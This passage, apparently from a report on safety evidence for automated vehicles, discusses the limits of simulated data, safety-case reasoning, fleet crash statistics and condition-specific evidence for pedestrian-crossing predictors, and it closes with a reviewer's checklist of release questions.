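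One of their lessons is that synthetic data are particularly weak for negative examples. A developer can model many kinds of pedestrian, but "not a pedestrian" covers everything else that might stand beside a road, and a simulator contains only the objects somebody put into it. A low false-detection rate in simulation may therefore be poor evidence of the rate on real roads. The same weakness affects estimates of a crossing predictor's false alarms, because people can stay on the kerb for many reasons that nobody has simulated.

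The inspections are also limited because the inspectors, who worked in automotive research and development, came from the same organisations as Borg and colleagues. Borg and colleagues treat the journal's peer review as the outside check, and because they published everything, other researchers can repeat that check. A manufacturer's safety case usually has far fewer readers.

### Whether the argument is enough

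Defenders of the standard's approach can point out that society has to decide whether the car as a whole is acceptable, and that a car with a mediocre predictor can be safer than one with an excellent predictor and weak brakes. On this view, asking for a certificate for the predictor alone is a mistake.

A safety case that judges the whole vehicle still needs representative evidence, and its assumptions about the predictor determine which components that evidence must cover. If the argument relies on a miss rate of one in 5,000, someone has to show that the rate holds on wet November evenings. If the argument would hold even with a much worse predictor, it needs evidence of how the emergency brakes and other safeguards perform in the same conditions, including when a van hides a child from every sensor.

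The statistical steps also require a stable environment that the company can sample, but people buy new kinds of scooter, cities redesign crossings, and pedestrians adapt to automated cars. Defenders answer that the standard's cycle of analysis, restriction and monitoring lets the company respond to these changes. Germany's separate approval of operating areas also keeps the environment smaller and easier to sample.

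This cycle works best when a change is slow and its first effects are mild, because monitoring reveals a new hazard only after people have been exposed to it. The cycle is a good reason to expect a car to become safer over time, but it isn't evidence that the car was safe enough at release.

Critics also stress that evidence about a component doesn't transfer automatically from one place to another. Defenders can reply that the company can collect new evidence in the new city, and Patel and Jung's applicability test gives it a clear procedure for doing so. The remaining objection is that this takes a lot of data, since accepting the predictor in just one new condition required more than 18,000 crossers in the running example. A company that can't collect that much can still restrict the function or rely on other safeguards.

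### What a fleet's crash record adds

Operators of large fleets can avoid much of this reasoning by counting injuries directly. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles driven through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is stronger evidence about a vehicle than any benchmark score. It reflects the combined effect of the predictor, the planner, the brakes and other people's reactions, and it doesn't require assuming a probability that a missed crossing injures somebody. The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a comparison of death rates. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same distance gives a far more precise estimate of their rate.

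But driving that is safe on average can include a dangerous condition. Suppose human drivers have the same injury rate everywhere, and a fleet's overall rate is 82% lower. In a condition that makes up 1% of the fleet's miles, its cars could have up to 18 times the human rate (0.01 × 18 = 0.18), but only if they had no injury crashes in the other 99%. In a less far-fetched case, the cars would have 10 times the human rate in the rare condition and be about 92% safer than humans everywhere else.

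Breaking the operator's record down by condition, as defenders can suggest, helps with common conditions. The limit in the running example requires 30 million km without an injury from a missed crossing. In a fleet record of 270 million miles (about 434 million km), only conditions that make up at least 7% of the driving reach that distance. The operator also has to know which conditions to separate. It can sort its crashes by rain or darkness, but not by an unusual reflection that nobody has noticed.

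Waymo's experience shows why it matters to break down safety results by driving condition. In November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure there, but let them keep driving on city streets, where their record was good. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so the problem would not have shown up in the injury statistics.

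Fleet evidence has two other limits for the Toronto company. First, a record of Waymo's cars in American cities does not show how another company's predictor will perform in a rainy European city. Second, a developer updates its software while the miles accumulate, so the record covers a series of versions. A good record across many updates is evidence of a reliable update process, but it is weaker evidence about the newest version, especially if that version contains a major change.

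Much of this dispute comes from the two sides using "certification" to mean different things. An authority can reasonably approve a car with an imperfect predictor if the approval names the operating area and the safeguards work in the conditions where the predictor fails. But the same safety case can't support a claim that the predictor misses at most one in 5,000 pedestrians who cross in a city where the company has no labelled crossings, because following the process, however carefully, doesn't show how often the predictor misses people there.

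### Ten questions for the reviewer

The reviewer can put these questions to the company before release. If any reply matches the right-hand column, the release should wait.

| Question | Answer that should stop the release |
|---|---|
| What exactly would the approval cover? | "The predictor", with no software version, vehicle or operating area named |
| Where does the limit on missed crossings come from? | A benchmark score or a published example, with no link to an accepted injury rate |
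| How many independent crossers were in the final test, and had the developers used them before? | The company counted video frames, or used the same people to choose the model |
| Does one threshold meet the limits on both missed crossings and needless braking? | The company measured the two at different thresholds |
| Who recorded what pedestrians in the new city actually did? | Nobody, because the company relied on Toronto outcomes or unlabelled video |
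| Does every condition on the Clause 7 list have its own result? | A condition failed or remains undetermined, and the car drives in it without extra safeguards |
| Do the validation drives match the weather, light and streets that customers will meet? | Nobody has compared them |
| What does the car do when a pedestrian looks unfamiliar to the model? | It ignores the person or keeps its speed |
| Can one cause defeat the predictor and its backup together? | The company multiplied their failure rates without testing for shared causes |
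| What happens after a software update or a missed crossing on the road? | Old test results carry over without review, or nobody has the authority to restrict the function |
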